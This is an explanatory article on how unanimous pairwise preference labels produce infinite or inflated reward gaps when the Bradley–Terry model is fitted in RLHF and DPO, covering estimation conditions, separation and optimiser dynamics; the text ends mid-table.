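# Infinite reward gaps from unanimous preferences in the Bradley–Terry model

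## Pairwise preferences and the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns the results of pairwise comparisons into scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to taste tests, where judges pick the better of two samples, and to sports leagues, where each game compares two teams. Developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The fitted model gives every answer a numerical reward, which then guides the language model's training. The difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt is the reward gap, written Δ.

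Suppose two answers are identical except that one misspells "government" as "goverment". Ten raters compare them, and all ten choose the one without the typo. Most of them would probably say the typo hardly mattered, but the reward gap that best fits their choices is infinite. It would also be infinite if all ten had chosen sound medical advice over advice that could kill someone. The Bradley–Terry model is fitted only to how often raters choose each answer, so a minor flaw that every rater notices can produce the same gap as a dangerous one.

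The typo is a fairly ordinary case. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) sorted comparisons by how hard they are for people to label. They gave grammatical errors as an example of easy comparisons, which raters label with high confidence, while tone and conciseness were harder to label.

### From choices to a reward model

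The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers ask people to compare two answers because people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, according to a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026).

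The running example comes from PRISM, a public data set of human feedback on several language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the user preferred that answer. From this exchange, the reward model receives a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response.

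Raters often supply more than a binary choice. Many interfaces offer a graded scale, such as five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and some early work used eight points with no tie. But developers commonly reduce the grades to a binary label before they train the reward model, as Lambert notes of the eight-point data. A rating of "slightly better" is then recorded the same way as "much better", so the model is fitted without information about how strongly raters preferred an answer.

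The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Where the prompt is fixed, r(y) is enough. In the last step of RLHF, the language model under training is called the policy, π, and the fixed model it starts from is the reference policy, π_ref. The policy is trained to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

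where the expectation runs over the policy's own answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same answers. It is zero when the two models coincide and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price of moving away. Developers include this KL penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that could chase reward freely would drift into answers that exploit its mistakes.

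The penalty also makes the size of a reward gap matter, not just its sign. Gaps of 2 and 20 rank two answers identically, but because the objective combines reward and penalty in one sum, the larger gap can outweigh the penalty for a much larger departure from the reference policy. An infinite gap outweighs the penalty for any departure, whatever the value of β. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, starts from the same objective.

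### The formula and its likelihood

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses y over y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = σ(Δ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equivalently, the odds of choosing y are e^Δ to 1. A gap of zero gives even odds, and each increase of about 0.69 in the gap doubles them. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the gap unchanged, so comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards.

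In the sports version, each team has a non-negative strength, and the odds that one team beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The reward is the logarithm of the strength. A team that never wins can have an estimated strength of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which helps explain the infinite reward gap. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a known drawback of the model, which is that its fitted probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1, and then no ordinary estimate exists.

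To fit the rewards, one looks for the values under which the observed choices are most probable, the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a data set of N comparisons, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l in each, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

with one term for each comparison. Every term is the logarithm of a probability, so it lies below zero, and it climbs towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Nothing in the expression rewards restraint. Only a comparison that went the other way can push back.

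### The estimate for one pair

Take a single pair of answers and n labels, of which k favour y. If the labels are independent, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(Δ) = k log σ(Δ) + (n − k) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of ℓ simplifies to

k(1 − σ(Δ)) − (n − k)σ(Δ) = k − nσ(Δ).

Setting this to zero gives σ(Δ) = k/n: the fitted probability equals the observed share. In terms of odds, e^Δ = k/(n − k), and therefore

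Δ = log(k/(n − k)).

The second derivative, −nσ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), is negative everywhere, so the curve has at most one peak.

| Labels for y | Observed share | Best-fitting Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | no finite maximum |

The formula divides by zero in the last row because no finite Δ maximizes the likelihood. With k = n = 10, the slope of the log-likelihood is 10(1 − σ(Δ)), which is positive for every finite Δ because σ(Δ) is always less than 1. A larger gap therefore always fits better. The probability of ten choices out of ten is about 0.001 at Δ = 0, 0.35 at 2.20, 0.90 at 4.60, and 0.9995 at 10.

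With ten unanimous labels, raising the reward gap from 0 to 2.20 makes the observed choices more than 300 times as probable, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 makes them less than 0.05% more probable. The labels are therefore good evidence against a small gap but barely help distinguish one large gap from another. The estimate is infinite because the labels set no upper bound on the gap. As a result, the table oddly shows a larger estimate for ten unanimous labels than for a hundred labels with one dissenter, though the hundred provide far more information.

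Gooding and Mansoor show two real examples of such pairs from a well-known collection of summary comparisons, each with 22 labels. One pair, about a road trip across the United States, split 11 to 11, so its estimated gap is zero. In the other, all 22 labels went to the same summary, so the estimate has no finite value. The losing summary there is clearly worse, but it covers much of the same situation in a more muddled way, so an infinite gap overstates the difference.

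### Unanimous samples and deterministic preferences

A preference is unanimous when every recorded label on a pair favours the same response. It is deterministic when the true probability that people choose that response is exactly 1. Determinism also covers choices nobody has recorded, so a preference can be unanimous in a sample without being deterministic.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, discuss two cases in which the estimated reward gap can be infinite. In the first, people always prefer y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model then needs an infinite gap, since no finite Δ makes σ(Δ) equal to 1. More data will not help, because the infinite gap is correct under the model. In the second, people prefer y with probability 0.8, so the correct gap is log 4, or about 1.39, but a small sample of labels may still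 all favour y. The chance of this is 51% with three labels, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The estimate is infinite in those samples, but more labels do help, because someone will eventually pick y′.

A sample of one label is always unanimous. When the true probability of preferring the more popular answer is 0.8, that label favours the less popular answer a fifth of the time, and the estimated gap is then infinite in the wrong direction. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe single labels as typical in reward modelling, where a response is compared with one other response, once. They contrast this with a public arena for ranking language models, in which 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons and each took part in over 26,000 on average. The arena resembles a sports league, which the formula suits well,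 but a reward-modelling data set is more like a league of thousands of teams that each play one game.

So we can learn little about the choosers from unanimity in such data. Even if all ten labels favour the popular answer, the true probability could be 0.74, which would produce that result about 5% of the time and corresponds to a gap of only 1.05. For the typo, the true probability is perhaps 0.98, because some raters skim, and the gap would then be 3.9.

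### Agreement among people and consistency in one person

Choice probabilities can arise because different people want different things or because one person chooses differently on different occasions. Azar and colleagues define the true preference in the first way, as the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers y. Sun and colleagues call this the canonical interpretation, in which each annotator has a fixed answer and the randomness comes from who is asked. They add that randomness in the judgement itself leads to the same formula.

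The distinction is older than the Bradley–Terry model. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone presented a similar model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, using a normal distribution instead of a logistic one. The model originally applied to one observer who judges the same pair repeatedly. To extend it to a group of observers who each judge a pair once, Thurstone had to assume that their perceptions also follow a normal distribution. This assumption seemed safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or English composition, and it required a group without odd splits of opinion.

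A pooled probability doesn't show how consistent each rater is. Suppose half the raters always choose bullet points over prose and the other half always choose prose. Every rater is perfectly consistent, and many may care a good deal, but the pooled probability is 0.5 and the reward gap is zero. The gap would also be zero if every rater tossed a coin. When ten raters agree about a typo, we learn that they agree with each other today, but we would need repeated labels from each of them to learn whether they would make the same choice next week.

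In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that in most of the widely used data sets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In PRISM, where they did find repeated ratings, one annotator had scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10 in the Bradley–Terry model. But they object that people with no preference also give variable answers, and a model of random choice does not distinguish the two cases.

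*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how consistently people make pairwise choices. Participants compared two answers to their own past queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them repeated some of the comparisons with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much" better and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly" better. As a rough guide, a person who picks one side with probability 0.8 each time would match their earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). These figures are hard to reconcile with deterministic choice, even for the preferences people called strong, though the sample is tiny and the pairs surely differed in difficulty.

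### What one dissenting label does

If one of the ten raters in the typo example picks the misspelt answer, the estimated reward gap Δ drops from infinity to 2.20. In general, one dissenter among n labels gives Δ = log(n − 1), which is 3.04 for the 22 labels on a summary pair and 6.91 for a thousand labels. An accidental click has the same effect as a considered objection. If raters misclick 1% of the time on a pair they would otherwise agree on, the estimate settles near 4.60, whether the difference between the answers is trivial or serious.

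Unfortunately, dissenting labels often disappear before training. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the standard practice when several annotators have labelled a pair is to merge their labels by majority vote. A nine-to-one vote, which implies a reward gap of 2.20, then becomes a single label, and the gap estimated from that pair alone is infinite again. The same study found that reward models favoured one response about as decisively when annotators were divided as when they largely agreed.

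Disagreement about a pair of answers can bound the gap between their rewards, but so can comparisons involving other answers, because a reward model fits many comparisons at once. Butler and Whelan recount that in 1957 Ford worked out exactly when these other comparisons bound the gap, for a fixed set of items.

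## Which sets of comparisons have no finite reward estimate

Ford's condition applies when every response has its own reward and raters have compared at least some of the responses with each other. All the estimated reward gaps are finite exactly when the responses cannot be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them (a response wins when a rater chooses it). A single response that never lost or never won violates the condition, because it can form a group of its own. Violations can be harder to spot when the groups are larger, as when ten responses have beaten each other but never lost to any of the other fifty. Ernst Zermelo had already proved much the same result in 1929, as Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*.

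### Why the condition works

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why such a split rules out a finite estimate. Doubling the strength of every item in the winning group adds 0.69 to each of their rewards. The gaps inside each group stay the same, while every gap between the groups widens in the winners' favor. This makes the observed choices more probable, and each repetition raises their probability again. If the two groups were never compared, the same shift leaves the probability unchanged, so the gap between them is undetermined rather than infinite.

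The other half of the proof is easier to see on a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Ford's condition holds exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any item to any other.

Suppose the graph is strongly connected and the rewards place i above j by D > 0. There is a path of arrows from j to i, meaning that j beat some item, which beat another, and so on until one of them beat i. If the path has m steps, the rewards rise by D over those steps, so in at least one of them the winner's reward is lower than the loser's by D/m or more. The model gives that result a probability below e^(−D/m), so the log-likelihood is below −D/m. Setting all rewards equal gives a log-likelihood of −N log 2 for N comparisons, so the best-fitting D cannot exceed mN log 2. This bound is far too loose to use as an estimate, but it is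 finite. Hunter also shows that the log-likelihood has only one peak, so the estimate is unique.

Sports results break the condition quite often. In the 2008 National Football League season, each of the 32 teams played only 13 of the others, and the Detroit Lions won no games. Yan (2014) uses that season as an example in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, and notes that Thurstone's model also has no finite estimate in such cases. Hunter had the same problem when applying an extension of the Bradley–Terry model for races to 87 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season. Four of them had finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them before fitting the model to the rest.

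### A chain of upsets

Suppose raters compare three responses to the same prompt, y, z and y′. They choose y over z in 9 of 10 comparisons, z over y′ in 9 of 10, and y over y′ in all 20. If the comparisons between y and y′ were the only data, the estimated reward gap between them would be infinite. But y′ beat z once and z beat y once, so a chain of wins leads from y′ back to y, and Ford's condition holds.

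Write a for the gap between y and z, and b for the gap between z and y′. The gap between y and y′ is then a + b, and the log-likelihood is

ℓ = 9 log σ(a) + log σ(−a) + 9 log σ(b) + log σ(−b) + 20 log σ(a + b).

The expression treats a and b alike, so they are equal at the peak. Setting the slope to zero gives

10σ(a) = 9 + 20(1 − σ(2a)),

which has the solution a ≈ 2.40. The gap between y and y′ is therefore about 4.8. The table compares this with three variations.

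| Data | y over z | z over y′ | y over y′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct comparisons of y and y′ | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| y beats y′ in 20 of 20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.79 |
| y beats y′ in 200 of 200 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 5.96 |
| 20 of 20, but without the win of y′ over z | 2.20 | infinite | infinite |

Most of the estimate comes from the two upsets. The chain alone gives a gap of 4.39, and the twenty unanimous labels add only 0.40. In the last row, y′ has no wins, so y and z form a group that won every comparison with it. The slope of the log-likelihood in b is then 9(1 − σ(b)) + 20(1 − σ(a + b)), which is always positive, so both gaps involving y′ diverge. Removing one label out of forty therefore changes the estimated gap between y and y′ from 4.8 to infinity.

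Unanimous preferences can even give a reward gap of zero. If y beats z, z beats y′, and y′ beats y, each in ten comparisons out of ten, then every pair is unanimous, but the preferences form a cycle and the best-fitting rewards are all equal.

Conversely, a gap can be infinite for two items that nobody compared. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams. Teams a and b split two games, c and d split two games, and a beats c once. That one game makes both a and b infinitely stronger than c and d, though b never played c or d. For this to happen, some pair with one team from each group must be unanimous, but it need not be the pair whose gap is being estimated.

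### Separation and overlap

Statisticians know the same problem from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case with one feature per item, set to 1 for the first item in a comparison, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. In 1984, Albert and Anderson sorted data sets for logistic regression into three types. Butler and Whelan translate the types into comparisons:

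- **Complete separation:** some set of rewards puts the winner strictly above the loser in every comparison. The fitted probability of every observed choice is 1.
- **Quasi-complete separation:** some set of rewards never puts a loser above a winner, but it needs at least one tie. Some fitted probabilities are 1 and others lie strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Overlap:** only equal rewards avoid putting a loser above a winner. All the estimates are finite.

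A single pair with ten unanimous labels is completely separated. The comparisons in the three-response example overlap, but removing the win of y′ over z makes them quasi-completely separated. Since y and z have each beaten the other, any rewards that never rank a loser above a winner must give y and z the same value.

Butler and Whelan also describe how to find the infinite gaps without fitting the model. The gap between two items is finite if paths of arrows run in both directions between them, infinite if a path runs in only one direction, and undetermined by the data if there is no path. One can then set aside the comparisons with a fitted probability of 1 and estimate the remaining gaps as usual. In *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) similarly say it is more reasonable to analyse two groups separately when one never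 beat the other. This is sensible for a sports league, but less so for a reward model, whose purpose is to score better responses against worse ones.

### Preference data with one label per pair

In the reward-modelling data that Sun and colleagues describe, N responses take part in only N/2 comparisons, so the graph splits into N/2 pieces, each with two responses joined by one arrow. If every response had its own freely adjustable reward, the data would be completely separated and the estimated gap in every pair would be infinite, even if the raters had chosen at random.

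Sun and colleagues compare this with a theoretical minimum for estimating N scores, which grows in proportion to N log N. For 100,000 responses, N log N is about 1.15 million, but such a data set would contain only 50,000 comparisons. The minimum holds only up to a constant factor, but the shortfall is large. Raters also normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own graph, which must be strongly connected by itself.

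A single rater's ranking of several responses also gives no finite reward estimate. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, but all six follow the same order, so the top response never loses and the data are completely separated. The estimated gaps can be finite only if some comparisons contradict that order, which requires either several raters who disagree or one rater who is inconsistent.

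More labels on the same pair make it more likely that at least one favours the worse response, but the number needed depends heavily on how lopsided the true preference is. If each label independently favours the better response with probability p, then n labels are unanimous with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. The second term, the chance that they all favour the worse response, is only 0.008 for p = 0.8 and n = 3, so almost all unanimous samples in that case favour the better response.

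| True probability p | True gap | Unanimous with 3 labels | With 10 labels | Labels needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 14 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 299 |

In a data set of 10,000 separate pairs with p = 0.99 for every pair, about 9,000 estimates would still be infinite after ten labels per pair. Collecting a few more labels therefore helps most with closely matched pairs, where the gap was already small, and least with near-unanimous ones.

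Hunter warns against treating standard errors in this model as the true spread of the estimate, because the estimate has a positive probability of being infinite.

### When finite estimates are likely

One can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results. Bong and Rinaldo ask when it is likely to hold, given the true rewards and the planned comparisons. They weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given side wins. An even comparison gets a weight of 0.25, while one with odds of 99 to 1 gets about 0.01, because it will rarely produce an upset. From these weights they calculate λ₂, which measures how strongly the comparisons connect the items. With d items and n comparisons, if λ₂ is at least 2(log d)/n, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d, which is 20% for a hundred items and 2% for ten thousand.

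*Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives a condition that requires less knowledge of the graph. It assumes that the true rewards of the n items stay within a fixed range and that each pair has at least some minimum probability of being compared. That minimum times n is roughly the smallest number of opponents any item can expect. If this number grows faster than (log n)², finite estimates exist with probability approaching 1, and all the estimated gaps approach their true values. Unlike many earlier results, this one allows some items to have far more opponents than others. A typical response in preference data has one opponent, whereas (log n)² is about 85 for ten thousand items, although the theorem is about growth rates and does not make 85 an exact requirement.

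Many labels on every pair can do the same job. If each pair has k labels, the chance that a pair lacks an upset shrinks exponentially in k, and *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) uses this to show that the graph is strongly connected with high probability. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) has an explicit bound. For n items whose strengths differ by a factor of at most κ, with at least L labels on every compared pair, the chance that any compared pair is unanimous is at most

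n(n − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L.

With ten responses and κ = 4, so that no true probability exceeds 0.8, 34 labels per pair bring the bound on the chance of any unanimous pair below 5%. Comparing all 45 pairs would then take 1,530 labels for one prompt. Ruling out every unanimous pair is stricter than Ford's condition, since the three-response example has one and still gives finite estimates. Even so, preference data have far fewer labels than this.

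### Rewards that share features

Reward models calculate rewards from the text instead of fitting a separate one for each response, so a label on one pair affects the estimates for others. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the response's numerical features, r(y) = w · φ(y). If d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, the log-likelihood is Σ log σ(w · d), and the model is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The data are completely separated if some w makes w · d positive for every comparison. Multiplying that w by ten makes every gap ten times larger and fits the labels better.

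Sharing reward parameters across prompts can make infinite gaps finite. Suppose a data set has a hundred pairs of responses, each with a different prompt and one label, and one response in each pair has one more typo than the other. The rater chose the response with fewer typos in 99 of the pairs. If each response has its own reward, all hundred estimated gaps are infinite, and one is in the wrong direction. If the reward depends only on the number of typos, the model fits a single weight, which the one contrary label keeps finite. The estimated gap is then log 99, or about 4.60, for every pair.

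Extra features weaken this protection, because each one gives the model another way to fit the exceptions. Butler and Whelan's four-team example shows this. Teams a and b split two games, as did c and d, and a won away at c. With team strengths alone, the five games are quasi-completely separated, and the likelihood cannot exceed 1/16 because each of the four split games gets a probability of one half. The home team won all four of those games, so a term for home advantage explains them, and a large enough gap in strength between a and c explains a's away win. With that term added, the same five results are completely separated, and the likelihood can get arbitrarily close to 1.

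If the feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as comparisons, then no finite estimate exists whatever the labels, because one can choose w to give every comparison any gap. The model can then fit even random labels with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2020) proves that, for logistic regression with many normally distributed features, a sharp boundary separates problems where a finite estimate exists from problems where it does not.

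A neural reward model learns its features as well as the weights on them, and it usually has far more adjustable weights than there are comparisons. Its last layer is typically a weighted sum, so multiplying that layer by a constant multiplies every reward gap by the same constant. Once the network ranks every training pair as the raters did, scaling up the last layer always raises the likelihood, so no finite setting of the weights maximises it. The scaling also widens the gaps between responses that no rater saw, including pairs the network ranks wrongly.

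A pair with conflicting labels rules out complete separation, but a flexible network can still fit a moderate reward gap for that pair while the gaps for the unanimous pairs grow without bound, as in quasi-complete separation. The extent to which shared parameters limit these gaps therefore depends on whether the network has to treat the disputed pair and the unanimous pairs alike.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, a suitable network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as labels accumulate. They measure the error with a version of the KL divergence that caps the log-ratio between true and predicted probabilities, because the ordinary version can be infinite. A model can do well by this measure and still assign a very large reward gap to a pair whose true choice probability is 0.99, because predicting 0.999999 instead of 0.99 adds little to the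 capped error.

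## How the gap grows during training and what stops it

Every training run ends after a finite number of steps, so the reward gap never becomes infinite in practice. When no finite gap maximises the likelihood, the gap in the finished model depends on the length of training, the step size and the optimiser.

### One unanimous pair

Take a model whose only adjustable quantity is the gap Δ between two responses. It starts at zero, and every label favours the same response. Gradient descent repeatedly moves Δ a small step in the direction that makes the labels more probable, in proportion to the slope of the log-likelihood. Averaged over the labels, that slope is 1 − σ(Δ), or 1/(1 + e^Δ). Very small steps approximate a smooth path called gradient flow,

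dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + e^Δ),

where the training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Rearranging gives (1 + e^Δ) dΔ = dt, and integrating from Δ = 0 at t = 0 gives

e^Δ + Δ = t + 1.

The gap Δ grows at first by about half a unit per unit of training time t. Once e^Δ is large, Δ is close to log t, so each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to the gap. With one opposing label in ten, the growth rate falls from 1 − σ(Δ) to 0.9 − σ(Δ), so the gap levels off at Δ = 2.20.

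| Training time t | Gap with 10 of 10 labels | Fitted probability | Gap with 9 of 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 | 2.2 |

The disputed pair's gap has settled by t = 100. The unanimous pair's gap keeps growing, but so slowly that it would not reach 20 until t ≈ 485 million. Its rise from 4.6 to 6.9 by t = 1,000 comes from longer training, since the raters were unanimous throughout.

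If a model learns the typo pair and the medical-advice pair equally fast, their gaps are the same at every moment, but it may well learn them at different speeds. Suppose one weight covers all typos, another covers all dangerous advice, and the loss is a sum over comparisons. For a weight with n unanimous comparisons, the equation becomes e^Δ + Δ = nt + 1. The gap for a flaw that appears in a thousand comparisons is then eventually larger by about 4.6 than the gap for one that appears in ten. Typos are probably more common than dangerous advice, so they could easily get the larger gap.

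### Many comparisons at once

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in logistic regression when some set of weights classifies every example correctly. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with d again the feature difference in a comparison, the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every comparison a gap ŵ · d of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin separator: among weight vectors of a given length, it makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

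A pair with a large gap Δ contributes only about e^(−Δ) to the gradient, so late in training nearly all of the gradient comes from the pairs with the smallest gaps. Their gaps grow roughly as log t, as in the single-pair case, and the gaps of easier pairs grow as larger multiples of log t. This growth never stops. With the hinge loss, which is flat beyond a set gap, gradient descent typically stops at a finite point that depends on where it started, as Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

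As the direction of the weights settles, the ranking of any two responses that the separator does not tie settles too, but the gap between their rewards keeps growing. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, log t doubles, so every reward gap roughly doubles too, even if no ranking changes. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so training the reward model for longer effectively weakens the KL penalty.

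Rankings can take a while to settle completely, because the error in the weights' direction shrinks like 1/log t while the training loss falls like 1/t. But Bao (2026) proves in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that, for a closely related loss, the weights point roughly the right way much earlier than the 1/log t rate suggests. Most rankings should therefore be stable while the gaps are still growing.

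A stable ranking can still be a bad one. Suppose a data set contains two unanimous comparisons, one where the rejected response has one extra typo and one where it has two extra dosage errors. The reward has one weight for typos and one for dosage errors. The shortest weight vector that gives both pairs a gap of at least 1 has a penalty of 1 per typo and 0.5 per dosage error, so in the long run the model penalises a typo twice as heavily as a dosage error. Gradient flow approaches this ratio of 2 slowly, reaching 1.66 at t = 1,000 and 1.82 at t = 1,000,000.

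Soudry and colleagues also warn that the loss on held-out data is a poor guide to when training should stop. If the separator misclassifies even one held-out example, the loss on that example grows like log t. As they trained an image classifier from epoch 50 to epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend watching the error rate instead, which is sensible for a classifier that only has to pick the right label. It is less sensible for a reward model, because a larger gap on a misranked pair does more harm but doesn't change the error rate.

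### Adam and the extension to DPO

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. As the gradients shrink, the division keeps the steps about the same size, so the gap grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm. This lasts until the gradient is about as small as ε, a constant that Adam adds to the divisor to keep it above zero. PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁸ by default, and the gradient on a single unanimous pair gets that small at Δ ≈ 18.4. With a step size of 0.0001, Adam would need roughly 200,000 steps to reach this gap, while plain gradient descent would need about a trillion.

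In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) find a similar scale for many examples at once, with weights of length of order log(1/ε) when Adam's steps start to resemble those of gradient descent.

Adam also heads for a different separator. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam converges to the separator with the largest margin for a given size of the largest weight, rather than for a given length of the whole vector. That result leaves out ε, and Fan and Szepesvári show that with a small ε, Adam first gets close to this separator and only much later turns towards gradient descent's. In the example above, Adam would at first raise both weights at the same rate, so a typo and a dosage error would count equally.

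Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) reports that Adam with one example per step converges to the same separator as gradient descent on some specially constructed data sets. So two reward models trained on the same unanimous labels can rank new responses differently because their optimiser settings differ.

DPO defines the reward through the policy, as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) up to a constant for each prompt. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) extend the maximum-margin result to this case. They assume that the preference pairs are separable, training follows gradient flow from the reference policy, and log-probabilities change linearly with the model's weights. Under these assumptions, the direction of the weight update converges to the maximum-margin separator. They acknowledge that linearity may fail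 when large models are trained.

Their experiments only partly fit the theory. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, on 100 preference pairs and measured the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The average difference was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. It was still growing at the end, as the theory predicts, but not logarithmically. It rose by 75 between epochs 100 and 1,000, a tenfold increase in training, but by only 42 during the hundredfold increase from epoch 1 to 100.

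The influence of the hardest pairs is easier to see. In a run with 1,000 pairs, Sasaki and Sato added up how strongly each pair had pushed on the weights during training. The top tenth of pairs accounted for 11% of the total after one epoch and 44% after 1,000 epochs.

### β as a noise unit and a step size

For DPO, write h for the log-ratio gap,

h = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The reward gap is then Δ = βh, and the loss on a pair whose label favours y is −log σ(βh). Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β has both a statistical role and an optimisation role in this loss. Statistically, if the KL penalty has weight λ and the random error in people's choices has spread s, the noise scale, then β = λ/s, so a log-ratio gap of 1/β corresponds to one unit of reward gap, measured in multiples of s. In optimisation,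 the slope of the loss with respect to h has size βσ(−βh), so a smaller β also makes each gradient descent step smaller.

Developers often expect a smaller β to let the policy move further from the reference policy. At a fixed step size, it can do the opposite. If training could adjust h directly, Kruzhilov's equation for a single pair would give

e^Δ + Δ = β²t + 1,

which is the earlier curve with time running β² times as fast. At t = 1,000, β = 1 gives a reward gap of 6.9 and a log-ratio gap of 6.9. Lowering β to 0.1 gives a reward gap of 2.2 but a log-ratio gap of 21.8. At β = 0.01 the reward gap is only 0.05 and the log-ratio gap 4.9. The policy moves furthest at the middle value, because at 0.01 training has barely begun, and at 1 a modest log-ratio gap is already enough to make the gradient tiny.

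Kruzhilov describes the end of training by a threshold g, the gradient size at which updates become negligible (the paper writes it τ). Setting βσ(−βh) equal to g and solving for h gives the log-ratio gap at which training stalls:

h = (1/β) log(β/g − 1).

If β is at most 2g, the gradient is below the threshold from the start and the policy should hardly move. As β increases beyond 2g, the gap at which training stalls rises to a peak at β ≈ 4.6g and then falls. The threshold combines the effects of gradient noise, the shrinking step size and the end of the run. A run with a longer schedule or less noise would stall later.

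To test the formula, Kruzhilov trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3, which has about 36,000 human preference pairs. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent with the same step-size schedule for every β. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. In a denser sweep, the divergence peaked at a β between 0.0025 and 0.003.

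The table shows some of these runs, with averages over held-out pairs. The reward gap is β times the mean log-ratio gap, and the last column uses g = 0.000637, which Kruzhilov fitted to the sweep.

| β | KL per token | Mean log-ratio gap | Mean reward gap | Stalling log-ratio gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.01 | none (β below 2g) |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | 0.03 | none (β below 2g) |
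| 0.002 | 0.83 | 122 | 0.24 | 380 |
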